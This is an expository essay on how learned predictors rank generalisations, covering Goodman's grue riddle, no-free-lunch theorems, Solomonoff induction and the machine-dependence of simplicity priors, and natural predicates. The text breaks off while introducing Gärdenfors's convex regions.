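# How learned predictors should rank generalisations: simplicity, natural predicates and extrapolation

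## Why the data leave the extrapolation open

A learned predictor is a system that gives outputs for new inputs after training on examples. Spam filters and large language models are learned predictors, and in a broad sense so is a jeweller who has handled a thousand emeralds and expects the next one to be green. Each of them predicts new cases using a generalisation, which is a rule that fits the known examples and also gives an answer for other cases. Extrapolation is using such a rule on cases unlike the ones it came from.

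A finite set of examples always fits many generalisations that disagree about the remaining cases, so a predictor needs a way to rank them. The best-known proposal is to prefer the simplest, usually formalised as the one with the shortest description. But the length of a description depends on the vocabulary, meaning which predicates (properties that a thing has or lacks, such as being green) count as basic. The proposal therefore needs an account of what makes one vocabulary more natural than another. Philosophers have argued about this problem, called the new riddle of induction, since the 1940s. Machine learning researchers met much the same problem in the 1990s, in results known as the no-free-lunch theorems.

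### Green and grue

The riddle first appeared in Nelson Goodman's three-page note *A Query on Confirmation* (1946). Goodman imagined someone who draws a marble from a bowl on each of the ninety-nine days up to and including VE day. Every marble is red, so this person naturally expects a red one on the hundredth day. Now let S be the predicate "drawn by VE day and red, or drawn later and not red". All ninety-nine marbles are also S, so under the theories of confirmation of the time they supported "the next marble is S". Since the next marble is drawn after VE day, this means that it will not be red. Goodman called predicates like "red" projectible, meaning that we may properly extend them from observed cases to unobserved ones, and asked for a general definition that would include "red" and exclude S.

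Goodman's later and more famous version, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), uses emeralds. An emerald is grue if it is green and first observed before some fixed future date, or blue and first observed after it. An emerald is bleen if it is blue and first observed before that date, or green and first observed after it. A grue emerald first observed after the date was blue all along, so no stone has to change colour.

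Suppose the jeweller's thousand emeralds were all found before the date and are all green. Then they are also all grue, because each satisfies the first half of the definition. Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, compares two arguments from these emeralds. One runs from "emerald 1 is green" through "emerald 1000 is green" to "all emeralds are green", and the other from "emerald 1 is grue" through "emerald 1000 is grue" to "all emeralds are grue". The arguments have the same form and rest on the same observations. If instances support a generalisation, both conclusions are equally supported, but the first implies that an emerald found after the date is green and the second implies that it is blue.

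Most people reply that "grue" is a trick word because its definition mentions a date. Goodman's answer was that this depends on where one starts. Take grue and bleen as the basic words, and the definitions of green and blue have to mention the date instead:

| Predicate | Applies before the date to things that are | Applies later to things that are |
|---|---|---|
| grue | green | blue |
| bleen | blue | green |
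| green | grue | bleen |
| blue | bleen | grue |

Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, argues that this symmetry is what makes the riddle new, since everyone already knew that a pattern can continue in more than one way. Swapping green with grue and blue with bleen turns the first two definitions into the last two. A ban on predicates that mention a time would therefore exclude grue in one vocabulary and green in the other, so whoever applies the ban has already chosen a vocabulary. A speaker of the grue language can also define a counterpart of "the same" by which grue things look the same before and after the date, so objecting that they look different does not break the symmetry.

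The puzzle does not need a date. The 1946 note contains a version in which S means "red and not marble number 100, or not red and marble number 100". Any boundary that separates the observed cases from some unobserved ones will work.

How strongly the data support a prediction can also depend on what counts as one observation. Goodman described a machine that tosses up a ball a minute, every third one red, and asked how far ninety-six tosses support the prediction "not red, not red, red" for the next three. The formal theory of the day gave 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3, or 4/27, if each toss counted as one observation, and 1 if each run of three did. The second answer looks right, but treating ninety-six patternless tosses as one observation would, in the same way, make it certain that the next ninety-six will repeat the sequence exactly.

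Norton thinks the symmetry defeats only the bare rule that instances support any generalisation, whatever its predicates. The symmetry holds only while the colour words stand alone. Ordinarily there are other facts about emeralds, and an account of induction that can use them is free to treat green and grue differently. That seems right, but those further facts then need justifying. One such fact, from Sober's *No Model, No Inference*, is that emeralds share a microstructure and microstructure determines colour. Anyone who believes this has grounds to expect emeralds to be alike in colour before seeing one. But the belief covers future emeralds as well as past ones, so it goes beyond anything in the sample.

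David Hume had earlier asked what justifies expecting observed regularities to continue. Goodman set that question aside and asked why we treat only some regularities as candidates for extrapolation. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (Scorzato, 2025) describes this as a puzzle about "our inability to explain our own assumptions". Goodman's own answer appealed to entrenchment, a predicate's record of use in past predictions. According to Scorzato, no answer has won wide acceptance in the seventy years since.

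### Why more green emeralds do not help

Probability theory makes the deadlock exact. Call the weight of a hypothesis before the data its prior. By Bayes's theorem, its weight after evidence E is

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E).

Let E be the fact that every emerald examined before the date was green. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both entail E, so P(E given H) is 1 for each hypothesis H, and the evidence multiplies both priors by the same factor, 1/P(E). If the green hypothesis was a hundred times more probable than the grue hypothesis before the evidence, it remains so afterwards. Sober concludes that only a difference in the priors can make one generalisation more credible than the other.

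Someone might hope to avoid the choice by favouring nothing. Neth (2026), in *Gruesome predictions*, works through what happens then in the smallest possible case, two emeralds that may each be green (G) or blue (B). There are four sequences, GG, GB, BG and BB, and a uniform prior gives each a probability of 1/4. The first emerald turns out green. That leaves GG and GB, with a combined probability of 1/2, so the chance that the second is green too is

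P(GG) / (P(GG) + P(GB)) = (1/4) / (1/2) = 1/2.

Suppose each of a hundred emeralds is either green or blue, and all 2^100 colour sequences have equal weight. Before any emerald is observed, the probability that the hundredth is green is 1/2. Observing that the first ninety-nine are green eliminates all but two sequences, one ending in green and one in blue. These two still have equal weight, so the probability that the hundredth is green remains 1/2.

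Sober points out that, in this case, observing a green first emerald raises the probability that "both are green" from 1/4 to 1/2 but leaves the forecast for the second emerald unchanged. The generalisation becomes more probable only because the observation has already checked part of it. A rule can therefore become far more probable as more examples fit it, even if those examples have no bearing on the next case.

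Learning needs an uneven prior over sequences, and one way to get one that seems reasonable is to give equal weight to each possible number of green emeralds. Zero, one and two green emeralds then have probability 1/3 each, with GB and BG at 1/6 each. After one green emerald, the probability of a second is now (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3, which is how most people think induction should work. But the same method can be applied to the number of grue emeralds. If the date in the definition of grue falls between the two observations, GB means that both emeralds are grue, BG means that both are bleen, and GG and BB each mean that there is one of each.

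| Equal weight to each | GG | GB | BG | BB | Chance of green after one green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sequence | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| number of green emeralds | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| number of grue emeralds | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

All three priors give the first emerald an even chance of being green, so none favours a colour. They differ only in which possibilities they treat as equally likely. An instruction to treat the possibilities equally has no definite meaning until someone decides how to divide them.

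Neth considers breaking the tie by requiring that the order of the observations make no difference. With three or more emeralds, the grue prior fails this requirement because it gives GBB a probability of 1/4 and BBG only 1/12. But a speaker of the grue language can require instead that the order of grue and bleen make no difference, and then the ordinary prior fails. Neth also offers a reason to prefer green that does not depend on language. The sampling is random, and an emerald's colour has nothing to do with when anyone observes it. This is again an assumption about how the data arose. It also leaves the learner with a prior that ignores order, and such a learner can never learn an alternating pattern. After any length of GBGBGB, the frequency prior still gives the next emerald a probability of about 1/2 of being green.

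### The no-free-lunch theorem

A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation to another that fits the data equally well. The term goes back to a 1980 paper by Tom Mitchell. Gordon and desJardins quote his definition, which covers "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. A prior is one form of inductive bias, and a network's architecture or training procedure can be another.

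The theorem extends the result about uniform priors from one Bayesian reasoner to every learning algorithm. Its standard source is Wolpert (1996), *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. A target function is the true assignment of outputs to inputs. If every possible target function is weighted equally, and error is measured by counting wrong answers on inputs outside the training set, then all algorithms have the same average error as random guessing.

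In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) illustrate the theorem with bowls of oatmeal. On each of three mornings, someone guesses whether breakfast will be tasty, using only the previous mornings as evidence. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible guessing methods. Every method, sensible or not, is right all three times in exactly one history, wrong once in three histories, wrong twice in three, and wrong every time in one. Its average error over the eight histories is therefore 1/2. This happens because, whatever the method guesses on a given morning, the guess is wrong in half of the histories that are still possible.

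Researchers usually choose among algorithms by cross-validation, which compares their success on data held back from training. By the theorem, always picking the algorithm with the worst score on that data works just as well, on average, as picking the one with the best.

How much this matters depends on whether all target functions should count equally. Sterkenburg and Grünwald take up an older criticism, that weighting them equally assumes a world in which the known labels carry no information about the others. Unsurprisingly, all algorithms tie in such a world, since nothing can be learned there. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) denies having advocated the uniform weighting, which he treats as a tool of proof. He adds that merely observing that the real world is not uniform does not show which algorithm suits it.

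Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a weaker statement that does not need the premise: for any algorithm that takes only data as input, there is a situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. This is the version to rely on. It implies that an inductive bias is unavoidable, but not that all biases are equally good.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, argue that experience cannot supply the bias from nothing, because learning which bias works is itself a learning problem and the same counting argument applies to it. They imagine a vast population of creatures, each wired to compute some function, in a world that kills those that give a wrong answer. After three days, every survivor has answered three inputs correctly. If the first generation was a uniform sample of all functions, the survival rate on the fourth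 day is still no better than chance. Sterkenburg and Grünwald require a less general assumption. Many standard algorithms take both data and a model that states the assumptions for the problem at hand, and such an algorithm provably does well relative to its model. The user then has to defend a particular assumption about a particular problem, not a general one about the universe.

Computer scientists, including Wolpert, usually present the no-free-lunch theorem as a formal version of Hume's argument. Lauc (2018), in *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?*, replies that its proof is Goodman's construction. For every concept that an algorithm learns well, there is a twin that agrees with it on all the training data and gives the opposite answer everywhere else. The algorithm loses as much accuracy on the twin as it gains on the original. The twin is a grue predicate,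 with the edge of the training set in place of the date. Lauc's reading fits the mathematics better, because Hume's scepticism also requires the claim that experience cannot justify induction without circularity, and the theorem does not contain that claim.

### Listing the rivals

The first step in judging a predictor, before any scoring, is to list the rival rules that fit the training data and look for a separating case for each pair. A separating case is an input on which the two rules give different answers.

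Ebtekar and colleagues give a small example. An unknown function maps whole numbers from 0 to 18 to whole numbers in the same range, with arithmetic that wraps round at 19. It sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. One rule that fits is f(x) = x. Another is f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), since the added product is zero at all three known points. At x = 0 the first rule gives 0 and the second gives 9, so 0 is a separating case, as is every other input outside the training data. Preferring small families of rules does not decide between them, because the first belongs to the family of straight lines, which has 361 functions, and the second belongs to a family of cubics of the same size.

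Suppose the answer at 0 is 0. That eliminates the cubic, but about 15 quintillion of the original 288 quintillion functions that fit the three known points also give 0 there. Any list of rivals contains only those that somebody thought worth writing down, so it already reflects a ranking. Once a case has been used to choose between rules, it also becomes part of the data that the surviving rule was picked to fit. Ebtekar and colleagues note that someone who draws rules at random until one passes a held-out test ends up with a rule that still performs at chance on all other cases.

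The size of a sample is therefore a poor guide to how far it supports an extrapolation. Whether we examine a thousand emeralds or a million before the date, none of them can distinguish green from grue. Nobody can obtain an emerald that does until the date passes, so a predictor that has to answer sooner can choose between the two only by its ranking.

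## Scoring rival hypotheses by simplicity

The usual way to measure the simplicity of rival rules is to write them all in one fixed code and count the bits. The length of a rule's shortest statement in the code is its description length. A rule with a description length of L bits gets a prior of 2^−L, so each extra bit halves its prior. This produces the uneven prior that learning requires, but it also makes the ranking depend heavily on the code.

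### From bits to probabilities

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) gives an example of a code with four code words: 0, 10, 110 and 111. No code word is the beginning of another, so a reader can always tell where one ends. If we toss a fair coin several times and write 0 for heads and 1 for tails, the sequence has a 1/2 chance of beginning with 0, a 1/4 chance of beginning with 10, and a 1/8 chance each of beginning with 110 or 111. These probabilities add up to 1.

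In any such code, called a prefix code, the total cannot exceed 1, because no run of tosses can begin with two different code words. This limit is Kraft's inequality, and it lets the numbers 2^−L serve as probabilities.

Conversely, any prior can be turned into a code in which a hypothesis of probability P has a code word of about log2(1/P) bits. So until someone chooses the code, "prefer short descriptions" only means "prefer hypotheses with a high prior".

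### Solomonoff's mixture over programs

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed using a code that can express any rule a computer can follow. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run any program, given enough time and memory. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that makes such a machine print x. For example, a short program can print a million ones, but printing the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly takes a program about as long as the list of results.

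Solomonoff did not pick out the single shortest program. His method keeps every program that agrees with the data and weights each by its length:

M(x) = the sum of 2^−length(p) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

M(x) is also the probability that the machine's output begins with x when coin tosses supply the program. To find the probability that the next bit is 1, divide M(x followed by 1) by M(x). Programs that have printed something else drop out, and the others keep their relative weights. (Some programs stop printing, so the probabilities of the two continuations can add up to less than 1. Rescaling repairs this.)

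Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, illustrates the idea with a string of ten zeros. A program that prints zeros forever takes two lines of Python, while one that prints ten zeros and then ones takes six. Solomonoff prediction gives the shorter program more weight, so it seems to predict another zero.

Hutter (2006) shows in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* that if the true sequence follows a rule with prior w, the probabilities that the mixture gives to wrong answers add up to at most ln(1/w) over the whole sequence. For a rule of L bits this bound is L × ln 2, or about 6.9 for a 10-bit rule. The bound holds because the mixture's probability for the whole sequence can never fall below w, the amount that the true rule alone contributes. That probability is the product of the probabilities that the mixture gave to each correct bit, so these cannot often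 be far below 1.

This limits the number of errors but not when they happen. As Hutter's *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) puts it, total bounds "give no guarantee on the next instance".

### The invariance theorem

The length of the shortest program that outputs a string x, written K(x), depends on the choice of universal machine. The invariance theorem states that for any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x, the values of K(x) on U and V differ by at most c bits.

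The proof relies on one language being able to carry an interpreter for another. Let q be the shortest program that makes V print x. Since U is universal, it can imitate V once it has V's label, a string of k bits. Bédard uses a program for U that starts with k zeros and a one, which mark the label's length, followed by the label and then q. U runs q as V would and prints x. This program is 2k + 1 bits longer than q for every x. Swapping U and V gives a limit in the other direction, and c is the larger of the two overheads.

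Because c does not depend on x, lecture notes such as *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) usually drop the name of the machine and write K(x). *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) reproduces a passage in which Kolmogorov expected "reasonable" machines to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. He thought this was close enough to give the text of *War and Peace* a practically unique complexity. A few hundred bits are negligible for a novel, but rules about emeralds are short, and a difference of a hundred bits changes the ratio of two priors by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

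The order in which we choose the machines and the string also matters. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that if we fix two machines and then consider longer and longer strings, the complexity per bit converges to the same value on both. If we instead fix the string and then choose the machines, the difference can be as large as we like. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to produce such a difference. Given a machine and any string with a long program, we can build a new machine that works in the same way except that one very short program makes it run the long one. The new machine is still universal, so the theorem still applies to it. *LT^2C^2* (2013) treats this dependence on the machine as a fundamental problem for short sequences.

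### Green and grue in bits

Suppose "all emeralds are green" takes 10 bits in a code based on ordinary colour words, and "all emeralds are grue" takes 30, because it has to specify the date. Their priors are then 2^−10 and 2^−30. In a code with grue and bleen as the basic words, the statement about green has to specify the date instead.

| Basic words | "All emeralds are green" | "All emeralds are grue" | Ratio of priors |
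|---|---|---|---|
| green, blue | 10 bits | 30 bits | 2^20 to 1 for green |
| grue, bleen | 30 bits | 10 bits | 2^20 to 1 for grue |

The favoured hypothesis leads by 1,048,576 to 1 in either case, and observing emeralds before the date does not change this ratio. The figures are consistent with the invariance theorem, with a constant of 20 bits.

Neth calls a machine that favours a switch of this kind "gruesome". One such machine can be built from an ordinary universal machine and a chosen position N in the sequence. If a program starts with 0, the new machine removes the 0, runs the rest on the ordinary machine and flips every output bit after position N. It leaves the output unchanged only if the program starts with a certain 21-bit marker, which begins with a 1. The new machine can print anything the ordinary one can. The two machines give the same predictions up to position N, so no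 test before then can distinguish them. For the next bit, the new machine favours the opposite of the ordinary prediction by 2^20 to 1.

Observations after N soon correct this, so the guarantee about total error still holds, with a somewhat larger total. But the extra errors come exactly where the two machines disagree.

Even in the ordinary language, comparing green with a single grue rule understates the competition, because there is a grue rule for every possible date. Twenty bits can specify 2^20 dates. Suppose that we find one emerald a day, that all of them have been green so far, and that the possible switches fall on the next 2^20 days, a period of about 2,900 years. Each switch rule has a weight of 2^−30. Together they weigh 2^20 × 2^−30 = 2^−10, exactly as much as the green rule, and the total is 2^−9. The probability of a switch tomorrow is therefore

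2^−30 / 2^−9 = 2^−21,

or about one in two million. But the probability of a switch at some time during the period is 1/2. A lead of a million to one over each rival amounts to even odds against all of them together.

Simplicity thus supports a prediction about the next case far better than one about a distant case. A simplicity prior still supports long-range predictions better than a prior that gives equal weight to each possible number of green emeralds. The equal-weight prior leads to Laplace's rule, which says that after n green emeralds, the probability that the next k are all green is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1). The table compares the two priors after 1,000 green emeralds.

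| Prediction | Prior of 2^−L | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| The next emerald is green | 99.99995% | 99.9% |
| The next 1,000 are all green | 99.95% | 50% |
| The next 100,000 are all green | 95% | 1% |
| The next 2^20 are all green | 50% | 0.1% |

Under Laplace's rule, the probability that all of infinitely many emeralds are green is zero, and it stays zero however many green ones are observed. The prior 2^−L gives such a hypothesis positive weight from the start, so evidence can confirm it, which Hutter considers an advantage.

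Some dates have shorter names than others. If a switch rule consists of the green rule followed by a code word for the date, Kraft's inequality ensures that all the switch rules together never outweigh the green rule. But a shorter name makes a switch on that date more probable. If one date took 8 bits instead of 20, a switch on that date would weigh 2^−18 and have a probability of at least 1 in 512. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) reports a similar general result, that Solomonoff's predictor gives a wrong answer at time t a probability of at least 2^−K(t). Its predictions are therefore poor at times that are easy to describe. By this measure, predicting the colour of the millionth emerald is riskier than predicting the colour of the 583,194th.

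### What a short rule guarantees

One theorem links short descriptions to success on new cases without assuming that the world is simple. Suppose that someone fixes a prefix code for rules, draws n examples independently from some source, and finds a rule of L bits that fits them all. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule's error rate on new cases from the same source is at most

(L × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

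This is the Occam bound, and δ is the accepted risk that the sample was misleading. For a 20-bit rule, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is (13.86 + 3.00)/1,000, or about 1.7%.

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) proves a version for a finite list of rules, and the same argument works for a prefix code. A rule with an error rate above ε fits n independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). If ε is the bound above, e^(−εn) equals δ × 2^−L. By Kraft's inequality, these values sum to at most δ over all the rules in the code. So the chance that at least one bad rule, of any length, fits the sample by luck is at most δ.

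Simplicity matters here because there are few short rules. At most 2^20 rules have 20-bit code words, and one that is wrong more than 1.7% of the time has less than one chance in 20 million of fitting all 1,000 examples. A rule that lists the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no examples needs about 1,000 bits, so the bound on its error rate is about 70%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The code must be fixed before anyone sees the data, because otherwise someone could give the list a one-bit code word and "prove" an error rate below 0.4%.

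This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem, because a short rule is not guaranteed to fit. If all possible assignments of answers were equally likely, short rules would rarely fit a large sample.

The theorem holds for every code fixed beforehand, including one with grue as a basic word. For 1,000 green emeralds and δ = 0.05, the ordinary code gives a bound of 1.0% for the green rule and 2.4% for the grue rule. The grue code swaps these figures, raising the green rule's bound by 1.4 percentage points, but this difference shrinks as the sample grows. The sample comes from before the date, so the bounds apply only to other emeralds from before the date. All four bounds are correct, because neither rule makes a mistake on those emeralds.

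Aaronson considers this restriction to the same source the theory's most serious drawback. The restriction fits a student who prepares for an exam with last year's problems, but not a scientist like Einstein, who makes predictions about phenomena unlike any observed before.

A more general version of the theorem replaces the bit count with the VC-dimension of the pool of rules under consideration. This is the size of the largest set of cases for which the pool contains every possible combination of answers. There are infinitely many rules of the form "yes if the number lies between a and b", but their VC-dimension is only 2, because no such rule gives yes for the outer two of three numbers and no for the middle one. A pool containing just the green rule and the grue rule has a VC-dimension of 1. The VC-dimension depends only on the rules' predictions, so changing the vocabulary doesn't affect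 it. But it describes the pool as a whole, so it can't be used to rank one member above another.

### Description length across a whole class of rules

Aaronson also replies to Goodman that we should ask how fast description length grows as the rules deal with larger problems, and that the choice of basic words has almost no effect on this. A person whose language has only grue and bleen can define green and blue once and reuse the definitions, which adds a fixed number of bits. Without definitions, each mention of green needs a long phrase. This might make descriptions ten times longer, but a constant factor cannot turn slow growth into exponential growth.

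Aaronson compares the grue language to a programming language that has no multiplication but does have the function F(x, y) = 17x − y − x² + 2xy. A programmer would define multiplication in terms of F and then forget about F. Exponential differences arise only between languages that differ in expressive power, for example if one has "for all" and the other has no equivalent. He therefore calls grue a "small-n effect", which matters less as learning problems become more complicated.

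This argument is convincing about how much data a learner needs, because the Occam bound depends on the total length of a rule. It is weaker about which rule to extrapolate. Suppose a theory gives the colours of 1,000 minerals, each green or blue, at 10 bits per mineral. It takes 10,000 bits in the ordinary language, and 10,040 in the grue language if the definitions of green and blue add 20 bits each. A rival theory, on which each of these minerals is grue or bleen, takes only 10,000 bits in the grue language.

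The two lengths differ by only 0.4%, but the ratio of the priors depends on the difference in bits. That difference is 40 bits, so the prior favours the rival theory by 2^40 to 1, or about a trillion to 1. The thousand minerals have not reduced grue's advantage.

Aaronson accepts that the choice of basic words could matter for predicting the colour of future emeralds. He agrees that why green goes with "the grain of the world" and grue against it is a real question. He thinks this question is more about the world than about human concepts, so analysing language alone will not answer it.

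### How universal is the universal prior?

In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) make the very large claim that Solomonoff's method solves the problem of inductive inference. The mixture gives some weight to every computable hypothesis, so it eventually learns any pattern that a program can generate. Hutter adds that no other prior computable by a short program improves on the mixture's error bounds by more than a constant.

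Hutter also shows that simple changes in how we describe or group the possibilities alter the mixture's weights by at most a constant factor. This is an advantage over weighting the possibilities equally, which gives opposite predictions depending on whether we count green or grue emeralds. But exchanging green and grue is also a simple change of description, and in the example above the constant factor is 2^20.

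#### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963, Hilary Putnam published an argument against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a formal logic of induction. He showed that no prediction method can meet both of two conditions: it should eventually predict correctly on every sequence that a program can generate, and a program should be able to carry it out.

Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no method meets both. Given any computable predictor, a program can calculate its probabilities at each step and output a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never settles on the right answers.

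Laplace's rule is an easy example. It starts with even odds, so let the first emerald be green. The rule then favours green, so let the second be blue, which restores even odds. Repeating these steps produces the alternating pattern that a prior of this kind can never learn. A better predictor would learn that pattern, but the same procedure, applied to the better predictor, produces another computable sequence that it fails to predict.

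Solomonoff's mixture avoids the contradiction because it is not computable. To calculate M(x) exactly, we would need to know which programs will ever print x, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will do so. A computer can approach the mixture's predictions by running more programs for longer, but it can never determine how close it has come. Sterkenburg concludes that there is no universal prediction method. Any approximation used in practice is a computable predictor, so Putnam's argument applies to it.

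Neth shows that the defenders cannot rely on two of their replies to critics at once. When critics object that different machines give different predictions, the defenders reply that the predictions converge as data accumulate. When critics object that the mixture is not computable, the defenders reply that computable approximations exist. But computable approximations based on different machines do not always converge.

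#### Bad universal machines

Even the exact mixture can correct a bad prior only if it receives evidence of its mistakes. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows what can happen when AIXI lacks that evidence. AIXI is a theoretical agent that uses a mixture like Solomonoff's to predict the results of its actions and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

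For any computable policy, such as always doing nothing, Leike and Hutter construct a universal prior that gives a large weight to a world in which any departure from the policy means zero reward forever. While the agent follows the policy, its observations in this world match what the ordinary mixture predicts, so its experience never counts against this world. Unless the policy's expected reward falls close to zero, the agent never departs from the policy and so never finds out that nothing bad would have happened.

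Another of their constructions uses a machine that scrambles the agent's first m actions so that, averaged over the machine's programs, they do not affect what follows. An agent that evaluates policies only over its first m steps then rates them all equally.

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI has no invariance theorem. Prediction is less sensitive to the choice of universal machine, because the next observation arrives whatever the predictor said, and changing the machine alters the total number of errors only by a constant. They warn, however, that if the shortest program for a sequence is longer than m bits, nothing guarantees fewer than m errors. Until it sees a case on which the rival hypotheses disagree, a predictor is in much the same position as an agent that never tests its policy.

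#### Does the theory support Occam's razor?

Sterkenburg argues that Solomonoff's theory does not justify Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simpler hypotheses, though people often cite it for that purpose. The mixture favours short programs and predicts well, but the proof that it predicts well requires only that every hypothesis has some positive weight. If a hypothesis has weight w, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of the hypothesis by at most log2(1/w) bits, whatever the reason for choosing w. Sterkenburg also cites a theorem that mixtures with any computable set of positive weights give the same family of predictors. The link with short programs therefore depends on how we write the predictors down.

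Sterkenburg also thinks that the theory offers little practical advice, because every computable predictor corresponds to some code, favours whatever is short in that code, and counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's mixture on some suitably chosen machine. He makes the same point about recent evidence that neural networks favour functions that compress well. This preference is one particular inductive bias, and researchers still have to find out which kinds of data it suits.

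The criticism seems right, except that some preference for short descriptions is unavoidable. The weights on an infinite list of hypotheses can add up to 1 only if all but finitely many of them are tiny, so in any language every hypothesis beyond a certain length must have a very small prior. This constrains only the far end of the list and does not determine whether green or grue should get the 10-bit description.

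#### The defenders' reply

Hutter conceded in 2006 that predictions for sequences shorter than a typical compiler "can be arbitrary". He proposes placing all our scientific knowledge in front of the new data and predicting how the combined string continues. Predictions from different reasonable machines should differ much less on such a long string.

This should help with ordinary differences, such as those between two programming languages. It does not help with the gruesome machine described earlier if position N comes after the end of the combined string. That machine's short programs reproduce all our scientific knowledge and the new data before they start to flip their output. The reply works only if "reasonable" excludes such machines, and the theory does not define that word.

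In 2009 Hutter listed the grue problem among those that needed more work. He called formally identifying natural universal machines the most important open problem in universal induction, and probably the hardest. In 2015 Leike and Hutter wrote that, despite attempts, no answer was in sight.

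## Choosing the predicates in which simplicity is measured

Hutter's open problem about natural universal machines has an older counterpart in philosophy, the problem of which predicates may count as basic when we measure simplicity. A useful criterion has to favour green over grue on grounds that a grue speaker couldn't equally use to favour grue. It should also rule out a more general trick, which Richard Feynman and others described and which Scorzato treats as the real test. For any theory, however contrived, we can define a quantity Ξ that equals zero exactly when everything in the theory holds. The whole theory can then be written as "Ξ = 0", which is about as short as a law can be.

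### Entrenchment

Goodman's own criterion, entrenchment, is how much people have projected a predicate in the past. When two generalisations fit the same evidence but conflict about further cases, Goodman's rule is to drop the one whose predicate has a much weaker record. People have projected "green" for thousands of years and "grue" hardly at all, so the rule keeps the generalisation that uses "green". Words that apply to the same things share a record, so every projection of the German "grün" also counts towards the record of "green".

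Past success alone could not favour "green" over "grue", because every successful prediction of "green" before the date would have succeeded with "grue" too. The two predicates differ only because people used "green" to make their predictions. By the same rule, a community that had always spoken of grue would be right to expect blue emeralds after the date. Goodman more or less accepted this. In his view, a category is right because it is entrenched, and no deeper fact explains why the entrenched categories are the right ones.

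Scorzato argues that the rule doesn't even describe what scientists do. It doesn't specify how to count experiments, so one repeated at home thousands of times a day might outweigh one at CERN that took twenty years to prepare. It also favours an old theory with a long list of ad hoc corrections over a new one that is simple and accurate. Goodman did let a new predicate inherit entrenchment from broader ones that cover it, which helps with the name of a new metal but much less with a concept as unfamiliar as the quark once was. Scorzato keeps one part of the idea, that past theories determine which features people record and a new theory has to fit those records.

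### Natural kinds and evolved similarity

In *Natural Kinds* (1969), W. V. Quine connected projectible predicates with natural kinds, which are groups of things that resemble one another. Two green emeralds are more alike than two grue emeralds when only one of the grue pair is green, so green things form a kind, unlike grue things. Quine thought that some standard of similarity must be innate, because a child who learns "yellow" from a few examples must already find some things more alike than others. Natural selection would explain why the standard works, because creatures that grouped things badly made bad predictions about food and danger and tended to die before reproducing.

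But selection can only have tested these standards on cases that had already come up. An ancestor whose sense of similarity was due to switch at some future date would have eaten the same berries as our actual ancestors and survived just as well. The same limit applies to the surviving creatures in Ebtekar and colleagues' thought experiment. One reply is that such a switch would need a biological clock connected to colour vision, which selection would not have favoured. This is plausible, but it relies on biology, which itself rests on earlier inductions with ordinary predicates.

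Quine was content with that circle, since he didn't think philosophy could justify science from outside. He also expected science to improve on the innate standards. For example, a marsupial mouse looks more like an ordinary mouse than like a kangaroo, but zoologists group it with the kangaroo. However, he could not find a satisfactory definition of similarity.

### Lewis's natural properties

David Lewis wanted a standard that did not depend on anyone's eyesight or language. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he argued that a small minority of properties, probably including mass and charge, are perfectly natural, and that things which share them are objectively alike. On his account, other properties are more natural the shorter their definitions are in terms of the perfectly natural ones.

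Lewis used this idea to fix the language in which simplicity is measured. He took the laws of nature to be the generalisations in whichever true theory best combines simplicity with strength. He saw that anyone could make a theory look simple by coining a predicate F that applies to things in a world where the theory is true, then stating the theory as "everything is F". This is another form of the Ξ trick. He therefore required every basic predicate to stand for a perfectly natural property. In that language "green" has a long definition, because many different surfaces reflect green light, and "grue" has a longer one, because it needs the definitions of both green and blue, plus a date.

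It is hard to know which properties are natural. Physicists have good candidates, but they found them by induction, and the evidence for charge fits equally well with a property that behaves like charge until next century and differently afterwards. Gärdenfors complained that natural properties are of no use in induction unless our minds can grasp them. Lewis partly answered this by arguing that if two interpretations of a word fit everything speakers have said and done, the better one assigns the word the more natural property. This may explain how people can think about natural properties, but it does not explain why predictions that use them should come true.

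### Convex regions of a quality space

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed a geometric criterion for natural properties in 1990. Each dimension of a quality space is a way things can differ, such as hue or weight. Each thing is a point in the space, and closer points represent more similar things. A property is a region of the space, and it is natural only if the region is convex, meaning that every point between two points in the region is also in the region.

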